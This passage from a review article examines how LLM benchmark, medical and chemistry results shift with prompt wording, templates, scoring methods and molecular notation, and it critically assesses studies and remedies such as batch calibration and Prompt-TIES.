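| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.4 points | 16.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 points | 19.2 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 points | 7.0 points |

Changing the scoring method removed three quarters of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about an eighth for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of Qwen3-8B's steadiness under option-probability scoring may reflect performance not far above chance, since it averaged only 49.8% on tests that mostly offer two or three options. Sadrieh prefers Rouge-L because people who use a model see what it writes. A model isn't robust for them if it consistently gives the right option a slightly higher probability than the others but writes something unusable under half the templates.

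Scoring faults could affect the rewording studies in the previous section to different degrees. SQuAD's F1 score works like the NarrativeQA rule, so part of the drop that Kostić and colleagues found there could come from the scoring. But synonyms also lowered scores on AMEGA, where an LLM judge marked the answers, and in Brittlebench damaged text still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by a few points when unreadable replies were left out. Small effects therefore remain under better scoring. Scoring faults are most likely where the effect is very large, as when quotation marks halved a small model's score.

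### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies, so that the marks did not depend on a program reading the answers. For each test they sampled 50 questions and took one model's replies under all 12 templates, using Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the others. Three students marked every reply, and the majority mark was used. These marks agreed closely with the LLM judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 over all the tests (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

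The paper treats the students' marks as evidence that templates have a minimal effect on correctness. The figures allow another reading:

| | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six tests | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of 24 of the 50 questions. Some of these switches between right and wrong have other causes. The MATH templates also changed the solved examples, the students often disagreed on NarrativeQA, and the models answered each prompt only once, so a rerun might have changed a few answers. But none of the switches came from a program failing to recognise a correct answer.

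A model's average score can stay almost constant while its results on individual questions change with the template. On ARC-Challenge, results changed on 14% of the sampled questions. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, 860 results never change and the model gets each of the other 140 questions right under half the templates, independently of the rest. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.9, or 0.6 percentage points. Gemma-2's actual standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.46 points, which is about what one would expect if one answer in seven depended on the template. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns of the same weakness in LLM judges, which can agree well with people overall while their verdicts on single items flip.

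Sadrieh measures how much of the variation between templates a comparison of average scores conceals. L is the difference between the model's best and worst score on a question across all templates, averaged over all questions. G is the difference between the highest and lowest average score of any template. The concealed share is 1 − G/L. For example, if one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second right, both average 50%, so G is 0, L is 1, and the concealed share is 100%.

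Across four models and 11 test sets, the share was 54%. It was above 70% on tests of whether a statement follows from a passage and on tests of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On HellaSwag it was 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Searching for a better template helps in a case like HellaSwag, but helps much less where each template fails on different questions.

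### Why a model's answer changes

#### Near-ties

At temperature 0, a rewording can change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives, much as rounding can. For two options, A and B, let d be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The probability of A is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose a rewording lowers d by 0.2 on two different questions.

| | d before | Probability of A | d after | Probability of A | Answer |
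|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.04 | 51% | −0.16 | 46% | changes to B |
| Clear preference | 2.94 | 95% | 2.74 | 94% | stays A |

The same push reverses one answer and leaves the other alone.

If this is right, answers should be least stable where the model is least sure. The human marks are consistent with this. Gemma-2 faced the same 12 templates on all three multiple-choice tests, and its correctness changed on 14% of the questions in the easy ARC-Challenge and 48% of those in GPQA Diamond. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, 2025) found that ambiguous items were a common factor in prompt sensitivity across advanced models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instruction made two LLM judges less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline, although the test had only ten questions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering*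 (Xie, Liang and colleagues) reports that higher average performance went with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. That also fits, but scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary whatever the cause.

#### The order and labels of the options

Models also tend to favour certain positions or letters regardless of the option's content, as if those options received a fixed bonus. In the case of the 27-year-old man, suppose the model favours chlamydia over lupus by 0.3 logits based on the findings, and adds 0.5 to whichever option is labelled A. If chlamydia is A, it leads by 0.8. If the two options swap places, lupus gets the bonus and wins by 0.2. If chlamydia's lead from the findings were 2, it would win in both orders. Such a bias therefore changes the answer only on questions where the model has no strong preference. For a small model, these can be most of the questions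 in a test, which fits OLMo's extreme results on HellaSwag.

Sadrieh describes two ways to estimate the bonus and subtract it. One shuffles the options of a few questions and measures how much the model favours each label regardless of which option is beside it. The other replaces the question with "N/A" and records which answer the model still favours.

#### A mathematical account

Neither near-ties nor label bias explains why a harmless rewording shifts the logits in the first place. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the reason inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability of the correct next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near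 one point, gives

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ says how fast the log-probability changes as each number in h changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The second line is only as accurate as the approximation. If the model brought prompts with the same meaning close together, the bound would be small and the two probabilities would have to be nearly equal. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each test. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product still rose. They also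 trained an image classifier for comparison, which mostly drew pictures of the same class together in its first three stages. They conclude that language models are sensitive to the prompt because they scatter prompts with the same meaning, where a classifier would cluster them.

A large bound doesn't show that the probability changes much. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound is 7, which allows the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But if the two hidden states differ only in directions that don't affect the answer, the actual change is zero. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only when h₀ and h₁ are close, and the main finding is that they end up far apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks, because they scaled the classifier's vectors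 to length 1. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth in distance may only mean that the numbers get larger in later layers.

Liu and Chu's experiment on the hidden states is better evidence. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell consistently, which shows, as expected, that the difference passes through the hidden state. They also found that in Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They attribute this order to the way software splits text into tokens, since a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces while a paraphrase keeps most tokens intact. Brittlebench found the same order in most models' scores, which damaged words lowered more than paraphrases did.

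They also report that the template explained more of the variation in the correct token's logit than the question did, but this doesn't mean that the template matters more for the answer. A template that makes the model likely to begin with "The" lowers the logits of all four letters, and if it lowers them equally, the model's choice among them stays the same.

### What the remedies achieve

Seleznyov and colleagues tested five ways of reducing sensitivity to layout against ordinary prompts containing two solved examples. Batch calibration did best and needed the least computation. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing, which removes a standing preference for one label. It raised the accuracy of all eight open models and significantly narrowed the range across layouts for six of them. The method relies on the right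 answers being spread fairly evenly across the labels. When the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the questions, its performance fell the most of the five, because it subtracted a preference that was now justified.

Averaging the probabilities over several templates narrowed the range for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, since one bad template can spoil the average. A third method, which penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the prompt change, ranked below the plain prompts in prediction quality. The other two methods retrain the model. Training on varied layouts gave the best accuracy but narrowed the range for only one of the eight models. Adding a penalty for disagreement between layouts lowered accuracy and widened the range.

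Most of these methods need access to probabilities or to the model itself. With a commercial model, a user can instead send each question in several templates and take the most common answer. Seleznyov and colleagues tried this on ten tasks with two models from 2025. The average range fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy barely changed. Both models were already far steadier than the small open ones (Llama-3.1-8B had a range of 16.1 points on the same tasks), although single tasks still moved by 8 to 10 points. The method requires one call per template for each question.

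More elaborate training has so far added little. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested two methods for making models less sensitive to the prompt, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method penalises differences between the output probabilities for equivalent prompts, and the other pulls their hidden states together. Both often did no better than training on varied templates, and under every method the gap between the best and worst template was still 40 to 57% of average performance. These results were scored with Rouge-L, so the scoring may account for some of that gap.

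The second of these methods is relevant to Liu and Chu's account because it produces the kind of clustering that they find missing. In his thesis, Sadrieh applied it to two small models at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The hidden states of equivalent prompts moved closer together, but neither model became more stable, and the Rouge-L score of one fell by 4.4 points. This kind of clustering is evidently not enough to make a model stable.

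Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, changes how the model learns from several wordings of one question. In training, each wording yields a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the adjustment to each parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings gave adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest adjustments. For each parameter, it then adds up the rest to find the dominant direction and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings give adjustments of +3, +2 and −4, the sum is positive, so the parameter moves by 2.5, the average of +3 and +2, instead of the 0.33 that a plain average would give.

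The next table shows how much the score on a single question varied across templates, counting only questions the model could answer under at least one template. Lower is better, and the baseline is ordinary training on shuffled templates.

| | Rouge-L, shuffled | Rouge-L, Prompt-TIES | Option probabilities, shuffled | Option probabilities, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
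| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

The variance in Rouge-L scores fell by 41% and 55% in the two small models, while their average scores dropped by 2.2 and 0.7 points. The two 8-billion-parameter models gained little or nothing. Sadrieh trained those through a small set of added parameters instead of adjusting the whole model, so we can't tell from the results whether size or the training method explains the difference.

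When answers are scored by option probabilities, the gain almost disappears, even in the small models. Prompt-TIES seems to have steadied what these models wrote much more than which option they rated highest. But it changed more than their phrasing. Sadrieh read the replies to six questions on which the ordinarily trained Llama-3.2-1B had switched between two properly written options when the template changed. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the six questions, and one of those four answers was wrong.

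## How much do medical results depend on the prompt?

Hospital software teams, doctors and patients all write prompts for medical models, and few of those prompts will match the wording that researchers tested. Rewording alone can change a medical answer, and careful prompt design can improve it. Patients may also leave out facts that a doctor would have included. Most of the medical experiments used small or old models, so they are better evidence of how these effects arise than of how large they are in the best models of 2026.

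### Instructions written by clinicians

*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) examines how much clinicians' own wording matters. The researchers hired 20 medical professionals, including doctors, nurses and medical writers, from countries such as the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan. Each person wrote an instruction for each of 16 tasks, based on a description of the task. The researchers dropped those who wrote poor instructions or did not finish, which left 12 people and so 12 prompts per task.

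Ten of the tasks were yes-or-no questions about hospital notes, such as whether a patient abuses alcohol or will die in hospital. In the other six, the model had to list items, such as every drug in a note. The seven models were open, had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and came mostly from the Llama 2 generation. The prompts contained no solved examples.

For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers report AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the same task and model, AUROC differed by up to 0.6 between the best and worst prompts. On the listing tasks, F1 differed by up to 0.4.

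Since AUROC can't exceed 1, a gap of 0.6 means that the worst prompt scored 0.4 or less, which is worse than guessing. A model that failed to understand the notes would score about 0.5. A lower score could be due to chance, because five of the tasks had only 86 patients each, or to the scoring method. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer words as the first word of the reply, though they acknowledge that a doctor would see the written reply instead. A similar method made Gemma-2 look erratic on ARC-Challenge when the template encouraged replies that began with other words. The 0.6 gap is therefore a poor estimate of the difference a doctor would have noticed between prompts.

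The 12 prompts may also differ in the information they contain, not just in wording, for example if one doctor defines alcohol abuse and another leaves the definition to the model. Only about half of the writers beat the median prompt with any consistency, and previous experience with LLMs did not fully explain who did. None of them could see the model's replies and revise their prompt, as a doctor at work could.

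The choice of prompt also affected how evenly a model performed across groups of patients. When Asclepius, a model trained on clinical notes, predicted death in hospital, its AUROC was up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients than for White patients. The sample included only 49 non-White patients, and only some of them died, so a few cases could account for much of that gap.

### Rewording the case itself

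Rewording a medical case can easily change the facts. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" share most of their words, and software that measures similarity may rate them as nearly equivalent. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check. They had GPT-4o-mini reword 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from a similar set, DiagnosisQA, in ten ways each, leaving the answer options unchanged. Three language models trained to classify whether one text follows from another compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed if at least two of the models classified each text as following from the other. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and a clinician accepted 1,761 of those.

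The study tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some with extra medical training. Each model's answer was the option letter with the highest probability, so random sampling can't explain any change in the answer when a prompt was reworded. For a typical model, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct.

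The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. On MedQA, 12% of rewordings changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer, and each question had about nine rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 12% chance of changing the answer, 68% of questions (1 − 0.88⁹) would have at least one change. The model's correctness changed on only 26%. That figure excludes switches between two wrong answers, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the model answered 66% of the original questions correctly. We would expect this pattern if most changes come from near-ties between answers.

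Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model on MedQA, with 72% of the original questions right, but it was also the least stable, as its answers changed between right and wrong on 37% of questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most stable, at 15%, but it got only 29% of the original questions right, so it had few correct answers that could become wrong. Medical training made no consistent difference to stability.

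Some kinds of rewording did more harm than others. Models changed their answers most when the question itself changed form, and often when everyday words replaced clinical ones, especially on MedQA. Spelling out or introducing abbreviations and switching between active and passive sentences had less effect.

These figures also depend on how the researchers ran the models. To save memory, they stored each model's parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. When they repeated the test on eight of the models at 16 bits, the share of DiagnosisQA questions on which Llama-3.1-8B switched between right and wrong answers fell from 20% to 12%. For Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, the share rose from 18% to 25%. A hospital that compresses a model to fit its own computers therefore cannot assume that published stability figures still apply.

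#### Looking things up in patient records

Results from patient records vary more. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues, who gave Llama 2 models 2,400 clinical cases. Performance varied by 8 to 50% with the phrasing and by 5 to 18% with the order of the information. But *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patient records, each asked in two wordings, and found that accuracy was close for most models and neither wording was consistently better. Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the two wordings had the same meaning 97.9% of the time.

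Differences between the tasks may explain part of this contrast. A model can copy a fact from a record, but to make a diagnosis it has to weigh several possibilities, so near-ties between answers are more likely. The Finnish test also used only two prompt wordings, so it could easily have missed one that worked badly.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that changes in sentence structure lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, which would mean several times as many errors. But the models tested were GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, a much smaller system from before the chatbot era, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

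### Choosing a treatment

Multiple-choice diagnosis tests don't cover what a doctor should do next, which often matters more than the name of the disease. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three open models that a hospital could run on its own machines: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B. Harada wrote six emergency cases, such as pneumonia that turns into sepsis, and revealed each in three stages. At every stage, the model gave probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, including antibiotics, oxygen and transfer to intensive care. Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, length and urgency, and ran the full test three times.

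To compare two sets of probabilities, Harada used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the two sets and m is their average, the distance is

√( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If there were only two actions and a new prompt changed their probabilities from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, the distance would be 0.21 with natural logarithms or 0.26 with base-2 logarithms. Harada's average distances ranged from 0.13 to 0.31.

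Changing the prompt affected every model's choice of actions more than its diagnoses. With gpt-oss 20B and no extra standing instructions, the average distance was 0.16 for diagnoses and 0.33 for actions. By the last stage, the model's first choice of action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and the standing instructions. One set of standing instructions, which asked for steady answers that kept to the evidence, reduced the average distance by 27% for Gemma and hardly at all for the other two models.

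Harada measured stability and did not judge whether any action was correct, so the 58% is not a rate of medical error. The eight actions are also not mutually exclusive. A patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and intensive care, so a model that puts fluids first under one prompt and antibiotics first under another may be recommending the same treatment. At a temperature of 0.2, some switches would occur even if the same neutral prompt were run twice.

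Several variants also changed the prompt's content as well as its wording. One included a cue about avoiding severe illness, which might reasonably lead a doctor to act sooner. Prompts about risk tolerance changed the answers most in three of the nine combinations of model and standing instructions. In another, a politeness marker had the largest effect, although no doctor would choose a different treatment because of it.

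In the last stage, under the instructions meant to steady gpt-oss 20B, 40% of its replies were invalid, meaning the program could not use them, so Harada could compare only the valid ones. Gemma's replies were all valid, but the action given as its first choice often did not have the highest probability in its own list. With the neutral standing instructions, the first choice had the highest probability in only 39% of replies at the last stage.

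### What a better prompt can do

The best-known case of prompt engineering in medicine is Medprompt, an elaborate prompt from Microsoft researchers. In 2023, a general model using Medprompt outscored models with special medical training on exam questions. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that newer reasoning models gained little from it. These models already do part of what an elaborate prompt made earlier models do.

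Solved examples can help too. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text from real practice, five randomly chosen examples clearly improved performance, with substantial gains for some medically trained models that had done poorly without examples. Several smaller and medical models often failed to give a valid reply, so examples may help partly by showing the model what a valid reply looks like.

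#### Simplifying leaflets for patients

*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which LLMs rewrote medical information for the public. Only one, by Fanning and colleagues, systematically compared prompts. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite 75 texts about plastic surgery, using either a short request to simplify or a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt named the readability scales and the target level, gave advice on style and examples, and told the model to keep the meaning. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 improved readability about as much as GPT-4.

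This shows that a prompt can make up for an older model on that measure, but the measure is narrow. The most common readability scale in these studies, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates the number of years of American schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Splitting every 20-word sentence into two 10-word sentences lowers the reading grade by 3.9, even if every difficult word remains. Krenn and colleagues note that "HbA1c" is short but unfamiliar to many patients, while "long-term blood sugar" is longer but easier to understand. A prompt that names the scale gives the model a target to optimise, so a lower grade may exaggerate the gain for readers. Nobody knows by how much, because none of the 31 studies tested whether lay readers understood the new texts. Across these studies, estimates of factual accuracy ranged from 48%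 to 100%.

#### Tuning a prompt for accuracy and stability

A prompt that gives better answers may still be fragile. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues at Century Health, a company that uses LLMs to extract information from patient records, note that one team may test a prompt and another may later edit it. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), they had an LLM improve prompts step by step. At each step, a program measured accuracy and the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the prompt. It then showed the LLM cases that had gone wrong and asked for better prompts.

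The three tasks were deciding whether a patient's record supports a doctor's request, judging whether another model's answer to such a request is correct, and identifying the type of multiple sclerosis recorded in a note. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-20B. Each test used 50 examples and three paraphrases, and the researchers repeated each tuning run three times.

When they tuned for accuracy alone, the final flip rate was between 7% and 45%. They then tuned for accuracy and stability together by maximising

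J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

This lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The table shows the results for the first task, which has yes-or-no answers.

| | Accuracy, tuned for accuracy | Flip rate | Accuracy, tuned for both | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 7.8% | 78.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% | 30.9% | 52.7% | 3.6% |
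| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% | 24.9% | 64.7% | 24.2% |

Llama-4's rise in J from 0.16 to 0.25, apparently the greatest success, may not mean that its answers improved. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a prompt that made the model reply "yes" every time would also give a J of 0.25, because the answers would be right half the time and never flip. A formula that gives stability this much weight can reward a model for ignoring the record, so it needs a minimum accuracy or a smaller weight on the flip rate.

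The other results are more encouraging. On the second task, joint tuning cut Haiku's flip rate from 8.9% to 1.8% but also lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 65.3%. With 50 examples, that is a loss of little more than one correct answer per run. After tuning for accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B reached 87% accuracy on multiple sclerosis, but 17% of its answers still flipped.

### When the patient writes the message

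Patients' messages contain spelling mistakes, emotion and uncertainty that textbook cases leave out. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features change a model's advice. The study used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. It left out cases in which the patient's sex obviously mattered, such as ovarian cancer.

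The researchers altered each text in nine ways, five with simple rules and four with Llama-3-8B. GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med each replied three times at temperature 0.7. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

At that temperature, advice changes between reruns of the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured this variation and subtracted it. The table shows the additional changes in advice for six of the nine alterations, averaged over the models and both sets of cases.

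| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expressive language | 12.9 points | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 points | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
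| All capitals | 5.4 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |

Typing errors, spaces and capitals contain no information about the illness, so changes of five to seven points in advice about staying at home show that the advice is unstable. The first three rows are harder to interpret because expressive language can make a pain sound worse, and many illnesses that both sexes can have are more common in one.

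Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise that the altered messages led models to recommend less care. Their figure counts only changes in that direction, such as advising a patient to stay at home when the answer to the original message advised against it. An alteration that also moved equally many patients towards more care would raise the figure just as much. They also report that overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that many changes cancelled out. The figure therefore doesn't show that models become less cautious on average, though each patient who wrongly stays at home is still at risk.

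The effects differed between male and female patients. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, models made about 7 percentage points more errors for women than for men. A medical reason for this gap is hard to think of, because spaces carry no information about sex and sex should not have mattered in these cases.

The study also included a diagnosis test with 1,333 cases, mostly from MedQA. All seven alterations used here lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether the model received the case as a single text or had to question a simulated patient. The average drop was 7.5 points for the single text and 7.6 for the longer conversation, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. It is also puzzling that such different alterations had similar effects. Putting everything in lower case lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and removing the patient's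 gender lowered it by 7 to 9. Any processing step that affected the altered cases but not the originals could produce the same pattern.

#### Comparing models with doctors

To test whether a rewritten message should change the advice, three of the same researchers and new colleagues showed such messages to doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They used four kinds of rewriting: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more expressive and making it more uncertain. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, gave 7,356 judgements on whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. For each original case, the correct answer was the majority judgement of three physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

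On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority answer 91.7% of the time. Individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time, even though their own votes had helped to set that answer. When the tone was more expressive, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Differences in difficulty may explain part of these drops, because the researchers rewrote the tone only of patient messages, while the original cases also included exam questions and structured scenarios.

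A second analysis avoids this problem. It compares each rewritten case with its original and keeps only cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting. The last column also includes the decision about managing at home.

| | See a clinician | Test or referral | All three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
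| GPT-4o | −6.0 points | −2.6 points | −3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 points | −19.5 points | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 points | +0.1 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 points | −3.4 points | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 points | −15.6 points | −13.0 points |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but comparing the models with them is unfair. The researchers chose the cases because the physicians' majority had stayed the same, so the physicians were bound to look steady. The models' losses don't depend on that comparison, and random variation between runs can't easily explain a fall of 13 or 14 points, because it would raise accuracy about as often as it lowered it. MedGemma was the most stable model but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

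In this study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often increased this tendency. This is compatible with the apparently opposite 2025 result if rewriting moves advice in both directions and each paper highlights a different one. The studies also used different models and obtained their advice in different ways. Neither study supports a general claim that emotional or badly typed messages make models too cautious or not cautious enough.

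GPT-4o, from 2024, is the only commercial model in the 2026 study. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points on general tests when prompts were paraphrased. The best current models may therefore be much steadier on patient messages too, but none of these medical experiments included a comparable model.

### Wrong answers and missing facts

A workable rule, suggested by the comparison with physicians, is that a model's advice should change between two texts if competent doctors would change theirs, and otherwise stay the same.

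The rule has limits. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that two texts can lead to the same yes-or-no decision and still differ medically. For example, a more alarming description might make a visit more urgent even if the patient needs one either way. Different physicians also judged the two versions of a case, so a change in the majority judgment sometimes reflects disagreement between doctors rather than a change in the text.

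Real patients raise a further problem because they leave things out of their prompts. The 27-year-old man from the MedQA case might write only that urinating has burned for three days. He might not mention unprotected sex, and he wouldn't know that his urine contained white cells but grew no bacteria. An ordinary bladder infection is a reasonable suggestion from that message, even if the same model answers chlamydia when given the full case. The model should also ask about his sexual history and suggest a urine test, without sounding certain of the diagnosis.

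Suppose a study finds that a model is right more often with doctors' prompts than with patients' prompts. The gap could come from the patients' vocabulary or from facts they leave out. Training on everyday language might help with vocabulary, and a model that asks questions might help with missing facts. To separate the two causes, researchers need a third prompt that contains all of the doctor's facts in the patient's words. Alkaeed and colleagues made this kind of change when they reworded clinical language into everyday language. These rewordings were among the most disruptive, so vocabulary matters for small models even when no facts are missing.

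Some tests let a model earn credit for recognising that information is missing. In the multiple sclerosis task of Kolbeinsson and colleagues, one of the six possible answers is that the note doesn't document the type. A model that changes its answer from a definite type to "not documented" when someone removes the relevant sentence has answered correctly both times. Most exam questions offer no such option, so the model has to guess.

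Exam questions also differ from real use in that the right answer is always among the options. In a 2025 study cited by Gourabathina and colleagues, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in licensing-exam questions with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell substantially. The facts about the patient stayed the same, but the model now had to reject every diagnosis offered instead of recognising a familiar one. This is a harder task, so the drop does not measure sensitivity to wording.

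Even a test with a realistic message leaves out the rest of the exchange. People decide what to tell the model, answer its questions and interpret its advice, and any of these steps can go wrong. "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions", a 2025 preprint by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. A high score on complete, well-written cases is therefore weak evidence that the model will help a member of the public who has to describe the problem unaided.

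## How much do chemistry results depend on the prompt?

A chemistry prompt can vary in the wording of the question and in the text that represents the molecule. Chemists use several notations for the same structure, and one of them allows many correct spellings of a single molecule. A model that correctly identifies the structure should give the same answer whichever notation or spelling the prompt uses.

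### Ways of writing aspirin

Most studies of LLMs in chemistry use SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The writer starts at any atom, moves along the bonds and notes each atom, usually leaving out the hydrogens. Parentheses enclose a side branch, "=" marks a double bond, and lower-case letters stand for atoms in an aromatic ring such as benzene. A repeated digit marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Because the writer can start at any atom, a molecule such as aspirin has many valid strings.

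| Form | Aspirin |
|---|---|
| SMILES, starting from the acetyl group | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` |
| SMILES, starting from the acid group | `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` |
| SMILES, starting in the ring | `c1ccc(C(=O)O)c(OC(C)=O)c1` |
| IUPAC name (international naming rules) | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| Image | a drawing of a six-sided ring with two neighbouring side groups |

A molecule can be written as several equivalent SMILES strings, and chemistry software can apply a fixed rule to pick one, called the canonical SMILES. *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, Hong and Madireddy, 2024) shows aspirin's canonical string beside five equivalents.

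Replacing one string with another for the same molecule is an unusually reliable way to change a prompt without changing its meaning, because software can confirm that both describe the same atoms and bonds. Nobody can check a paraphrased medical case that strictly. However, the two strings have little in common as text, which is what a language model receives. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) points out that the tokeniser may also cut a string into pieces that correspond to no chemical unit.

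Other changes of notation are less neutral. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) includes isomeric SMILES, which can record a molecule's handedness, among its nine text formats. For example, `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` is one of the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine, while `CC(N)C(=O)O` could be either. Mirror-image forms can act differently in the body, so the information lost by dropping the `@` can matter. The everyday name "aspirin" doesn't spell out the molecule's structure, but it lets a model draw on what people have written about the drug, so a question that uses the name may test memory more than chemical reasoning.

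### ChemDIRT

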